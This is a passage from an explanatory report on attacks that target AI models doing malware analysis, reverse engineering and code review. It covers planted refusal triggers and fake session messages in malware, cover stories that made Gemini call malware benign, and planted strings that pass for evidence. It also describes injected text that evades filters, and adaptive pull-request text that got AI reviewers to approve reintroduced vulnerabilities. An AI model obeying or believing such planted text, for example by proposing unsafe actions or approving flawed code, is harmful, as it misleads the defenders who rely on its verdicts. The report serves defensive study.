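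SentinelLABS thinks the aim is to make the model abort, shorten or refuse its analysis. Most of the messages it describes are false reports about the model's session, whereas Skynet's text was an instruction. A model that treated these reports as true would have a sensible reason to stop, since continuing after repeated failures could produce unreliable results. SentinelLABS named the malware macOS.Gaslight after this attempt to make the model doubt its session.

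SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Much of the published reasoning depends on XProtect, the malware scanner built into Apple's computers. XProtect detects the sample under a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity, and a related sample also matches another such family. Outside readers can check the matches but must rely largely on SentinelLABS for the connection to North Korea.

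The report does not describe any test of the 38 messages on a model, but it does show why one would matter. When SentinelLABS wrote its analysis, none of the VirusTotal engines that examine a file without running it had detected the sample. Apple's rule matches only that exact file, so even a slightly altered copy would escape it. A SOC could fall back on older tools if its model stopped while analysing Hades, but those tools might have reported nothing for this sample, and the model's analysis could have been the team's best chance of noticing the malware.

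### From a false verdict to no verdict

Skynet's author and the npm attacker wanted a model to call their code harmless. The Shai-Hulud string and the messages in macOS.Gaslight are meant to prevent analysis, and the comment in Hades may have been meant to do both. A handful of samples can't establish a trend across all malware, but attackers have good reasons to switch from seeking a harmless verdict to preventing analysis.

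To make a model call a malicious file harmless, planted text has to outweigh the code the model is examining. Planted text can instead stop the analysis by triggering a refusal, which doesn't require explaining the code. AI companies train models to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction, and some add separate filters that can interrupt an answer. A filter that detects a forbidden subject may not distinguish between an analyst asking for help with a weapon and an analyst asking about a file that mentions one. Training models better to ignore commands in data would not necessarily fix this, and a stricter filter could make a refusal easier to trigger.

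Zscaler warns that a scanner which counts "refused to analyse" as "nothing found" will let the malicious package through. It recommends always examining a file further when the scanner gives no verdict, rather than clearing it.

That rule prevents the worst result, but the attacker still gains time while the file waits for a person. Shai-Hulud and its successors can spread quickly. Zscaler reports that on 11 May 2026, TeamPCP published 84 infected files through one open-source project within six minutes. If a model's refusal leaves one of those files in an analyst's queue for an hour, other companies may have installed the package long before the analyst makes the right decision.

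A refusal can also stop an analyst from using the assistant on other files. Many assistants send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new question. Frichette points out that if the poisoned text stays in that history, the model will keep refusing until someone removes the text or starts a new conversation. Anthropic's change fixed this for its own test string, but any other text that reliably triggers a refusal could cause the same problem.

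A refusal can also reveal an attack. Few software packages have a legitimate reason to discuss nuclear weapons, so a model's refusal to read one is suspicious. Frichette recommends an alert when refusals rise sharply. Analysts may learn to ignore these alerts if safety filters often block harmless material, and this risk is greater for biology software, which can legitimately cover sensitive subjects. Several of the Hades packages were biology tools. None of the companies suggests that the attackers chose biology tools for this reason, but the choice could have made a refusal look like an ordinary mistake.

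### A cover story inside the file

In *ALIBI* (September 2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues at 78ResearchLab in Seoul tested a cover story on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The text presents malware as part of a legitimate security product, and neither gives commands nor tries to stop the analysis.

The experiment began with 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware. An extraction tool listed each program's readable text, system functions and other details. Each model then assessed each file once, giving a verdict of benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation.

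For the attack, the researchers added a section to each program that the computer never runs. In it, they claimed that the program belonged to a security product and that its suspicious abilities were normal functions of that product. They also changed details elsewhere in the file to match this story. These details can look like independent support for the story, though they all come from the attacker. The code that runs stayed the same, so the malware should have worked as before, but the researchers did not run the altered files to check.

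Choi and colleagues measured the effect on the 35 of the 50 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had called malicious before the attack. With the cover story added, Gemini called 30 of them benign, gave one a weaker verdict than malicious, and still called four malicious. When the researchers used explicit commands instead of the story, Gemini called none of the 35 benign.

The test with commands also works as a control, because it used the same model and programs and delivered the text by the same route. If any extra text had confused Gemini, or if its verdicts often changed by chance between readings, Gemini should have called some of the 35 benign in that test too. The comparison is less useful for judging commands in general, because the researchers had refined the story after earlier versions failed, while the commands were the crude kind that models now often resist. LevelBlue's subtler commands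 worked on the models it tested, so a subtler command might have done better on Gemini as well.

Under attack, the other two models never judged a file benign. The table shows how many files each model judged benign and how many it judged less than malicious, including those it judged benign.

| Files | Model | Benign | Less than malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 |
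| | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 |
| 40 Linux programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 18 |
| | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 |

Lowering a verdict from malicious to suspicious can help an attacker because analysts often deal with the most serious verdicts first. But the Windows figures probably overstate this effect on GPT-5.5 Pro. The 35 programs are the ones Gemini called malicious before the attack, and GPT-5.5 Pro may already have been less sure about some of them. In the paper's confidence results, GPT-5.5 Pro called nine files suspicious both with and without the story. If all nine are among the 35, the story lowered at most 16 of the model's verdicts rather than 25. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 could have the same problem, though the confidence results list only one such file for that model.

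Choi and colleagues also found small drops in confidence when a model still called a program malicious. The confidence score fell by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and by 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7. Both drops are statistically significant, but one of 0.019 is unlikely to change what an analyst does. A drop that small would matter more in a system with a fixed threshold, such as one that isolates a computer only when confidence exceeds 0.9. The models also report these scores themselves, and the scores may not match how often the models are right.

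The attack was weaker on Linux, where Gemini labelled 16 of 40 malicious programs benign after the researchers changed the story to describe a Linux security product. Many of these programs resembled the malware that takes over routers, cameras and other small devices connected to the internet. Choi and colleagues think the story failed more often because security software has little reason to behave like that. This is plausible, but the Linux programs may also have been easier to recognise. GPT-5.5 Pro labelled 39 of the 40 malicious even with the story present. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

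### Why a model can reject a command and accept a story

Developers train models to be suspicious of instructions that appear in data, but a cover story contains no instructions. The model still weighs the evidence and explains what the program probably does, as the defender asked, but it counts the attacker's cover story as part of that evidence.

Spyware's claim to be security software is also hard to dismiss, because both kinds of program watch other programs, restart with the computer and report to a remote server. An honest description of a real security product could therefore look much like the false one, and a model that rejected every such description would flag legitimate software. Reassuring comments in source code pose a similar problem, because honest programmers write them too.

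Choi and colleagues compared three stories on Gemini. A claim that the program was a sample for academic work changed 14 of the 35 verdicts to benign, and a claim that it was a tool for authorised security testing changed 18. The story about a security product, which gave an innocent reason for the particular functions in the file, changed 29. A story that explained the file's contents evidently worked better on Gemini than a general assurance that the program was harmless.

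The gap between commands and believable claims is probably not specific to Gemini, since Pandey and Bhujang found a similar gap when another company's model classified logs.

When Claude Opus 4.7 kept a malicious verdict, it often explained that the story itself was suspicious. Genuine products rarely contain remarks assuring analysts of their innocence. Claude also compared the program's functions with what the named product would need. A model needs to judge whether to believe such claims even when the text contains no command for it to refuse.

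The researchers then tried to produce this behaviour in Gemini through its instructions. In a new prompt, they told the model that the attacker controlled the text and other details inside a file, and that it should verify any claims the file contained about the program. The prompt did not mention cover stories. In a new comparison, Gemini called 29 of the 35 programs benign with the ordinary prompt and 15 (42.9%) with the new one. It also called all 15 of those programs benign with the ordinary prompt, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

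Those 15 benign verdicts show the limits of asking a model to verify something without giving it the means. A conventional tool can check whether a company's digital signature on its software is valid, but Choi and colleagues' extraction tool did not pass the result of such a check to the model. Gemini therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a program came from the named company. The researchers recommend, but did not test, running the signature check separately and telling the model which claims it confirms.

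Two other gaps make it hard to predict how the prompt would perform in a SOC. The researchers wrote the story before the test and did not revise it to beat the new instructions, as a determined attacker might. They also tested only malicious programs, so the study does not show how many false alarms about real security products a prompt that makes a model distrust every claim might cause.

### The 15 programs Gemini missed before the attack

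Gemini failed to identify 15 of the 50 malicious programs as malicious even when they were unaltered. Choi and colleagues were right to exclude these from the attack success rate, because the cover story did not cause those mistakes. But a SOC has to count them. If Gemini's verdicts on those 15 had stayed the same under attack, it would have identified only four of the 50 programs as malicious.

Some of the 15 may have received a "suspicious" verdict, which could still lead an analyst to look at them, but the paper does not give a full breakdown. Even a complete defence against planted text would not prevent these errors.

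Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, detected 39 of the same 50 programs before the attack, slightly more than Gemini did. After the researchers added the cover story, 10 of the 39 escaped detection. The extra text and altered details changed features of the file that Defender's detection methods rely on, even though Defender does not interpret the story. The researchers do not report how many programs escaped both Defender and Gemini, so the results do not show how well the two would protect a team using both. They also limited the attack to analysis that does not run the file, and the malware would still behave maliciously in a sandbox.

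Gemini 2.5 Pro was already a leading model when Check Point wrote about Skynet in June 2025, and it is the only model in the study that classified attacked programs as benign. Many SOCs will have moved to newer models. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did much better against this story, but the researchers compared different stories only on Gemini, and a story that works well on Gemini may not be the most effective one against another model.

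None of the real samples described above contains a cover story as complete as the one in the study. Malware authors may not have used one yet, but the samples are weak evidence of that, because crude text is much easier to find. Koi's scanner flagged the npm package because it looks for code that tries to manipulate AI tools, and a request to forget everything stands out in a JavaScript file. A well-made cover story would look like ordinary product information. If it led a model to label the file benign, an analyst might never have a reason to open the file.

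## One planted string that looks like several pieces of evidence

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts usually combine a disassembler with a string extractor, which lists the file's readable text, and often add a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximation of the source code. Each tool has its own weaknesses, so analysts have good reason to trust a finding more when several tools support it.

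If an attacker plants a string at one place in a program, it may appear in the string list, in the decompiled code and in a summary that other software made from both. All three displays are accurate, but a language model that reads them together may treat them as three confirmations of the claim in the string, when they confirm only that the string is in the file.

Models seem prone to this kind of mistake. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave three AI agents 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions and studied the logs of the failed attempts. They identified four weaknesses, including too much trust in what the tools displayed.

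### From a planted string to a confirmed finding

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, gives the example of a harmless program containing a string which suggests that credential dumping, the theft of stored passwords, is switched on. The false claim can reach an analyst's report in five steps:

1. A string extractor lists the string. This shows that the text is in the file.
2. A decompiler shows a line of code containing the same string. This shows that the code refers to the text.
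3. The software that prepares the model's input copies the string into a field for the program's possible capabilities. Nobody has observed anything new, but the field's name makes the text look like a conclusion.
4. The model drafts a report that calls credential theft confirmed, and cites all three records.
5. A checking program counts three suitable records and lets the claim through.

None of these records shows the program stealing a password. To confirm the claim, an analyst would need to find code that reads stored passwords and that the program can reach, or record the program stealing a password.

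An attacker could use such a string to turn a harmless file into a decoy. A planted name could also lead a team to assign real malware to the wrong family and search its systems for the wrong traces.

Security companies already build systems that rely on agreement between tools. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes one for analyzing Mac malware, in which four AI agents each operate a different reverse-engineering tool. Each agent must accept or reject the claims of the agents before it, and a further round of review follows. In an early run, one tool misread a slash in the address of the attacker's server as an underscore, and another tool got it right.

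This kind of review catches errors that only some tools make. It would not flag a planted string, because every tool would read the string correctly. The agents might still reject the string's false claim, since SentinelOne requires them to tie each capability to a location in the program and show the code there. SentinelOne does not report testing the system with planted text.

### Three failures and how Santos-Grueiro tested them

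Santos-Grueiro describes three failures that can happen even when the tools have read the file correctly. A model may treat program text as an instruction, for example by obeying a note in the file to skip the network checks. It may treat program text as proof, as in the credential theft example. Or it may treat a suspicion noted in an earlier analysis as a confirmed finding.

The experiments used small, harmless Linux programs written for them. Each program had a clean version and an altered version with planted material, and both behaved the same way in a fixed set of tests. If a model made a false claim only about the altered version, the planted material was the likely cause.

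A broad survey of 30 programs and four models found only a weak effect. With no safeguards, the planted material achieved its aim in 38 of 480 cases (7.9%), and the difference between clean and altered programs could have been due to chance. Santos-Grueiro then ran narrower tests on 20 new programs with two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 40 cases per test. Success rates were much higher in these tests, but they show what particular attacks can do, not how often planted text works in general.

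### Counting records or grouping them by origin

Santos-Grueiro compared two ways of checking the claims in a model's draft. In both, ordinary software does the checking, using a table that the model cannot edit. The table lists which tool produced each record, where the record is located in the program and what kind of evidence it provides.

The simpler check counts records separately:

1. It looks up every record the model cited. If one is missing from the table, it does not confirm the claim.
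2. It keeps the records that are the right kind of evidence. Text alone cannot confirm that a program has a capability, for example.
3. It counts the remaining records. If there are enough, it marks the claim as confirmed. Otherwise it downgrades the claim, for example to a hypothesis.

Records that display a planted string can pass the second step, presumably because the program's code refers to the string, so they look like evidence about code.

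Before the final decision, the stricter check groups records from the same place in the program and counts each group once. One version also groups records from different places if the table shows that they derive from a common earlier item. The threshold for confirming a claim stays the same. In the credential theft example, the three records become one group, which is too few to confirm the claim.

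Santos-Grueiro applied both checks to the same 40 drafts about programs with a planted false claim. The check that counted records separately confirmed the false claim in 23 drafts, while the check that grouped them by origin confirmed it in none. In another 40 drafts, the evidence supported the claim, and both checks confirmed it every time.

The wording and citations in each draft were identical for both checks, so the difference must come from the grouping. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave every record its own made-up origin. The stricter check then made the same decision as the simpler one in all 384 comparisons.

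### The test with three real tools

In the next experiment, Santos-Grueiro ran three real tools on 16 more programs: the decompiler Ghidra and two program-analysis tools, r2pipe and angr. The same two models received the tools' combined output and produced 32 drafts for each condition. The table compares the two checks in both experiments.

| Experiment | Claim | Confirmed when counted separately | Confirmed when grouped by origin |
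|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programs | False, with planted text | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| | True | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 16 programs, three real tools | False, with planted text | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| | False, with nothing planted | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| | True | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The simpler check confirmed every planted claim when the models received the tools' combined output. For eight of the programs, Santos-Grueiro gave the models one tool's output at a time, and the check confirmed none of the planted claims. In 47 of the 48 drafts from these runs, the model cited no suitable record for the false claim. Combining the output changed how often the string appeared, how prominent it was and how many tool names accompanied it, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes made the models cite it.

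Using fewer tools to avoid the problem would be risky. Ghidra's output alone was enough to confirm all 16 true claims in this test, but r2pipe's was enough for only nine and angr's for five.

The results also depended on how the check defined a common origin. In eight of the 16 programs, all three records pointed to the same place in the file. In the other eight, they pointed to different places but derived from one earlier item. When the check grouped records only by place, it still confirmed all 16 false claims about those other eight programs. It rejected them only when it also traced how each record had been derived.

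At first, the false claim still appeared in the report even when the checks correctly rejected it. The models' drafts included a free-text answer that the checks did not cover, and this answer repeated the false claim in all 32 cases. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by building the final report only from checked claims.

The evidence about notes from earlier analyses is much thinner. In 8 of 16 cases, a model asked to store an unconfirmed suspicion as a confirmed finding, and the evidence check downgraded it before it was stored. When the models later retrieved the notes without new evidence, none tried to upgrade a suspicion to a confirmed finding, so the experiment didn't test whether the safeguard would prevent that. SentinelOne's agents pass a table of verified capabilities from one to the next, so a false entry could spread, although later agents are instructed to challenge it.

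### What grouping by origin cannot fix

The grouping check depends on a correct record of where everything came from, and the system has to make that record while the tools are running. If the system first turns the tools' output into plain text, a later check cannot reliably recover the connections. The check also cannot detect a connection that is missing from the table.

An attacker might respond by planting the same claim in several unrelated places. Each place would then count as a separate origin unless the table linked them. Choi and colleagues did something a little like this when they changed details in different parts of each file to match their cover story. Santos-Grueiro warns that different origins do not prove independence, but does not report an attack designed to exploit this.

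Putting everything the attacker wrote into one group would go too far, because the attacker wrote the whole program, including the code that would show what it really does. Requiring the right kind of evidence is probably a better protection against scattered strings, since an attacker can't make a program steal passwords just by adding text about it.

Grouping doesn't fix ordinary errors either. As the table shows, six of the 32 drafts about clean programs contained a false claim that both checks confirmed. In the earlier experiment, Santos-Grueiro also counted the answers that completed the task, used the required format and made the right safety decision. Grouping raised this count from 130 to 153 of 320, so more than half still failed at least one of these requirements.

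All of these programs were artificial and harmless, and the checks were tested on drafts from only two models. Real malware is larger, and attackers often hide or scramble its contents, which could make origins harder to record. The perfect scores against planted claims are good evidence that the method works when its records are right, but weak evidence of how often those records would be right in a SOC.

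### Telling the model that its sources are the same

A simpler remedy would be to tell the model that several records have the same origin and let it adjust. Research on news and medicine suggests this works for some models but not others.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether four models would accept 80 false claims about invented people. Given one news report per claim, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. Given three identical reports from different invented outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. When all three copies came from one outlet, the rates were only 0% and 62%, so the variety of outlets mattered as well as the repetition. A planted string might likewise be more convincing when it appears under the labels of three different tools.

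The researchers then added a note saying that all three reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to zero. The rates for the two smaller models hardly changed, at 74% for Llama 3.2 and 82% for phi4.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to accept a repeated claim when it was reworded. It accepted every claim that appeared in three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that the reports were rewrites of one story. Reverse-engineering tools also present the same string in different forms, so their output may resemble rewrites more than exact copies.

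This may help reconcile the result with *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that most models greatly discount exact repetition. That study also found that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the claim is unverified. A note about where evidence came from would therefore need to come from the defender's own records, because an attacker could write one too.

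Some models can recognise that two documents share a source and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 papers from clinical trials, including two from the same migraine drug trial. Asked directly which paper came from a separate trial, the model answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the original trial as independent support in all five attempts. The same thing happened with two other treatments.

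In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four of five attempts to none. These are very few cases, but GPT-5.5 was also one of the two models Santos-Grueiro used, so its ability to recognise a shared origin should not reassure a security team much.

Counting every source only once can also discard real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with artificial problems in which two sources each produced three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. In one version, errors in reports from the same source were independent, so every report added information. When instructed to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 problems, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability.

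Three displays of one string are close to exact copies, so counting them once loses nothing. A string and a recording of the program's behaviour are different evidence, even though both come from the same file. Santos-Grueiro's check counts the recording separately, but an instruction to count each file once would lose it.

### When the model obeys text inside a program

Counting pieces of evidence more accurately does not help if the model treats program text as an instruction. Santos-Grueiro tested this failure with planted text meant to make the model propose an unsafe action. When program text was mixed into the rest of the input, the two models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, compared with none of the 40 clean cases.

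Presenting the program text separately and marking it as data reduced the unsafe proposals to 15 of 40. Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment used a similar structured prompt, which also reduced successful attacks without ending them.

Santos-Grueiro then added a check outside the model. For each action, the model must submit a form that names a tool, its settings and the reason for using it. Ordinary software compares the form with a list of permitted tools, the analyst's permissions and fixed limits. For instance, it refuses unrestricted access to the command line and connections to addresses the attacker chose. Text planted in a program cannot grant permission, so the check does not have to detect it.

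The check denied all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst, but only eight of those 40 cases met the standard for completing the task.

In the later experiment with real tools, the planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The check had nothing to deny, so the evidence that it stops unsafe proposals comes from the earlier 15 cases. It should also work against more persuasive text, because such text would not change the list of permitted tools. The check does not protect against a false report, because a report needs no permission.

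### Automated attacks and the filters meant to stop them

In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) of the US Naval Postgraduate School focused on false reports. They connected an AI agent to Ghidra and gave it four small programs with planted text. The text imitated a record of the agent's own work, in which the decompiler failed and a second attempt produced different code. The false system messages in macOS.Gaslight similarly imitate an analysis session.

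The agent described the false code in all four cases. It reported that one program calculates Fibonacci numbers when it actually prints a greeting, and that another adds two numbers when it actually checks for a file and creates it if necessary. An automated search had found wording that worked on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The same files also misled gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model that the search had not used.

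The larger model listed the greeting, which contradicted its report, among the text that the program prints, but left it out of its conclusion. In another case, it described the contradictory text as left over from older code.

Crawford and colleagues did not test leading commercial models or realistic malware. Ghidra cuts off very long strings, which limits how complicated the false program can be. The researchers also expect a human analyst to notice such a long, pointless string easily. But if an agent reports only its conclusion, the analyst may have no reason to look at the string.

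A filter could remove planted instructions before the agent reads them. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) tested two kinds of filter on 20 altered programs. One searched for the forged markers that made the planted text look like a conversation. It missed all 20 files when the markers used a different style of bracket. That change also weakened the attack, but the attack still misled Qwen3-8B on eight files and gpt-oss-120B on ten.

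The other filter was a small neural network trained to recognise planted text. It flagged all 20 programs from their string lists, even after the change of brackets, but only 15 of 24 functions in decompiled code. That gap is serious because the agent reads the decompiled code, and an attacker can store text so that it appears there but not in the string list. When the researchers hid text this way, the filter flagged nothing in the string lists, and the attack misled the model on 18 of 20 programs.

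The neural network also raised false alarms. On a separate test set, one in six of the texts it flagged was harmless. The proportion would probably be higher in a SOC, where a much larger share of files is harmless.

Crawford and McClure then ran adaptive attacks, repeatedly revising the planted text to get past the neural network filter and mislead the model. They succeeded with all 20 programs when the filter read string lists, and with 13 of 20 when it read decompiled code.

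Those 13 make the filter look more useful than it may be. In a further test on 16 programs, the researchers could also change the false code, and they again succeeded with 13. For the other three, they found text that passed the filter but did not mislead the model, so they evaded the filter on all 16.

This search relied on probability scores from both the filter and the model. An attacker would not normally see those scores for a company's private system, so the same success rates might be hard to reach. If the company uses a filter and model that anyone can download, the attacker could run the search privately and send the company only the finished file.

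## Reassuring text that makes AI code review miss vulnerabilities

Most software teams review changes to their code before adding them to the product. On sites such as GitHub, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. Some projects now have a language model review every pull request automatically, and some maintainers ask a chat assistant for an opinion. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry count in which AI took part in reviewing 14% of 40.3 million pull requests.

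An attacker who targets code review usually wants a project to accept a vulnerability that they can exploit after the software is released. Unlike the npm package described earlier, which stole passwords itself, the harmful change usually contains no malware and may be as small as deleting one line that checked a length.

Besides the code, the contributor writes the pull request's title and description, the branch name, the code comments and the commit message, a short note stored with the change. The author's name may be unreliable too, because most programmers do not sign their changes cryptographically. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, sends the model the title, branch name and description in the same message as the code. Honest contributors use this text to explain what a change is for, so a reviewer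 has good reason to read it.

### Five ways to introduce the same code

Alexopoulos and colleagues first measured how much one sentence about the code could change a model's verdict. They used 247 vulnerable files and 250 fixed ones, written in C, PHP and JavaScript. Of the four kinds of flaw, two let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for some data, and two let a visitor's input run as database code or as a script in someone else's browser.

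Each model had to say whether a file was vulnerable and, if so, identify the line. The request began in one of five ways:

- **Neutral:** a plain request to look for potential vulnerabilities.
- **Mild warning:** the person asking thinks there may be a security issue.
- **Strong warning:** the code has a named kind of vulnerability, and the model should find it.
- **Mild reassurance:** the person asking believes the code is secure and wants the model to verify this.
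- **Strong reassurance:** someone has reviewed the code and found it free of a named kind of vulnerability, and the model should confirm this.

The paper first appeared in March 2026, and its latest version covers six models. These results are from an earlier version that covers four inexpensive models, with reassurance tested on the vulnerable files and warnings on the fixed files.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Mild reassurance | Strong reassurance | Fixed files flagged: neutral | Mild warning | Strong warning |
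|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 74.1% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 43.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 94.3% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.1% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 97.6% |

Strongly reassuring text cut the number of files in which GPT-4o-mini detected vulnerabilities from 240 to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results changed much less, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

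In these tests, the reassurance came from the person asking for the review. The request also changed from looking for flaws to confirming that there were none, so a model that agreed was partly following instructions. A contributor doesn't write the review request, so the later tests with pull requests are closer to a real attack.

### Detections and false alarms

GPT-4o-mini's neutral detection rate was 97%, but it also flagged 97% of the fixed files. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of each set. A "vulnerable" verdict from either model was therefore almost no help in telling whether a file was vulnerable. Detection rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer's accuracy, because flagging every file would give a rate of 100%.

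The researchers also checked whether each detection identified the real flaw. With the neutral request, only 29% to 42% did. Their percentages work out to these numbers of real flaws found among the 247 vulnerable files:

| Model | Neutral | Strong reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 72 |

After strong reassurance, DeepSeek V3 flagged 106 fewer vulnerable files but found only nine fewer real flaws, so most of the reports it dropped were wrong. The paper marks the drops for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as statistically significant, but a difference of nine files in 247 could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped finding most of the real flaws they had found without the reassurance.

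The accuracy of the reports alone would be just as misleading. After strong reassurance, 89% of GPT-4o-mini's detections were correct, up from 32%, because it made only nine detections.

Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that reassurance affects models far more than warnings do, by a factor of up to 114. That figure comes from GPT-4o-mini, which already flagged nearly every fixed file, so a warning could add at most about three percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose flagging rate had more room to rise or fall, the ratio was 4.4. Oddly, a mild warning made Haiku flag fewer fixed files.

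### What independent studies found

Shahriar and colleagues measured how reassurance affects false alarms, which the table above does not show. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. They varied what the model read about the code's author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan.

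Detection and false alarm rates rose and fell together, by nearly the same number of percentage points. Whatever the context, between 49% and 55% of the flagged code was vulnerable. Half of the collection was vulnerable, so flagging code at random would have done about as well. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob, since it changed how readily models called code vulnerable but didn't make them better at telling which code was.

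An attacker can still exploit this kind of effect, because they only need to make the model report fewer vulnerabilities. One of the strongest reassurances, a statement that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly, lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request. The statement is true and makes no claim about the code, so fact-checking would not expose it.

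Specific claims about the code work somewhat differently. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations vulnerable and fixed functions, along with true and false notes from a program-analysis tool. Detection was up to 19 points lower when a note falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present than when notes about the same operations were true. Accuracy never fell significantly when a note claimed that a check in fixed code was missing, because models often looked for the check and found it.

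This supports the conclusion that reassurance is more dangerous than warning, using a measure that partly accounts for models that flag nearly everything. It also suggests that this is because a warning directs the model to the relevant line, while reassurance discourages it from looking.

Liu and Gao also cite a contrary result from Thornton, who found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. A test that small could miss a moderate effect. The comments may also have been less persuasive than text tailored to a particular change, and tailoring matters a great deal in the pull-request experiments.

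### Putting old vulnerabilities back

In the second part of their study, Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to get harmful changes approved. They chose 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 real software projects and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. Claude Code reviewed 17 of them, and the commercial review service CodeRabbit reviewed 16. The researchers worked on copies, so none of the changes reached a real project.

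Ready-made text mostly failed and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. The earlier version of the paper describes a test of this approach on GitHub Copilot with 34 vulnerabilities that all four models in the survey had missed after strong reassurance. Copilot recommended accepting six of the changes, gave mixed advice on six and rejected 22. The researchers count the first two groups as successes, a rate of 35%, but clear approvals make up only 18%.

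In the other approach, an adaptive attack, the attacker ran a private copy of the project's review system, read its objections and had a model revise the pull request's text to answer them, up to ten times. This is realistic for open-source projects, which often publish their review instructions and may see only the attacker's final version.

Reviewers accepted 32 of the 33 changes with the persuasive text, compared with four of the same 33 without it. The text therefore reversed at least 28 of the 29 original rejections.

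Answering the reviewer's objections evidently made the attack much more effective than trying again. When the researchers submitted the rejected changes ten more times without persuasive text, Claude Code accepted them in 4% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 8%. The researchers also took the 17 cases in which the first persuasive version had failed and generated ten new versions of each without using the reviewer's objections. At least one version was approved in seven cases, but none of those versions was approved in all five repeat reviews.

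### One change from proposal to merge

Suppose a web application lets customers download their invoices. The server finds each invoice by adding the requested file name to the invoice folder's path. Years ago, someone discovered that a specially written name could lead out of that folder to files containing passwords. The project fixed this by checking that the final path is still inside the invoice folder.

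An attacker submits a pull request that deletes the check. The attacker claims in the description that the check breaks downloads for customers whose invoices are on another disk, which may be true. The description also says that the web server already blocks dangerous names, which is false, and that every test passes, which is true only because no test covers the old flaw.

The model detects that the change removes a security check and compares this with the description. The description's claim that another safeguard exists fits the code, and the model can't check it against the web server's settings. It therefore treats the removed check as redundant and recommends approval. A busy maintainer sees the favourable review and merges the change. If the project merges approved changes automatically, no one needs to read the change.

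The experiment included a vulnerability of this type, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. In the earlier version of the study, Claude Code first objected that the contributor's argument was partly wrong. After the researchers revised the description, it approved the change, reasoning that a broken safeguard is worse than none because it gives false confidence. When they removed the description, it called the same change a critical vulnerability. In another case, it published a comment about missing spaces when given the persuasive description, but reported a critical flaw without it.

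Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that their texts would make human reviewers suspicious, but they did not test this.

### Removing the text or telling the model to ignore it

The researchers then removed different parts of the contributor's text and counted how many harmful changes each reviewer still accepted.

| What the reviewer received | Claude Code accepted (of 17) | CodeRabbit accepted (of 16) |
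|---|---|---|
| The change without persuasive text | 1 | 3 |
| All the persuasive text | 17 | 15 |
| Description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message removed | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments removed | 1 | 4 |
| All three removed | 1 | 3 |

With only the description removed, CodeRabbit still accepted 11 of 16 changes, because the commit message or the comments could still influence it. With all three removed, both reviewers accepted only the changes they had accepted at the start, so the text had caused the other approvals. A contributor would still control function and variable names, and the researchers warn that a misleading name could also influence a model.

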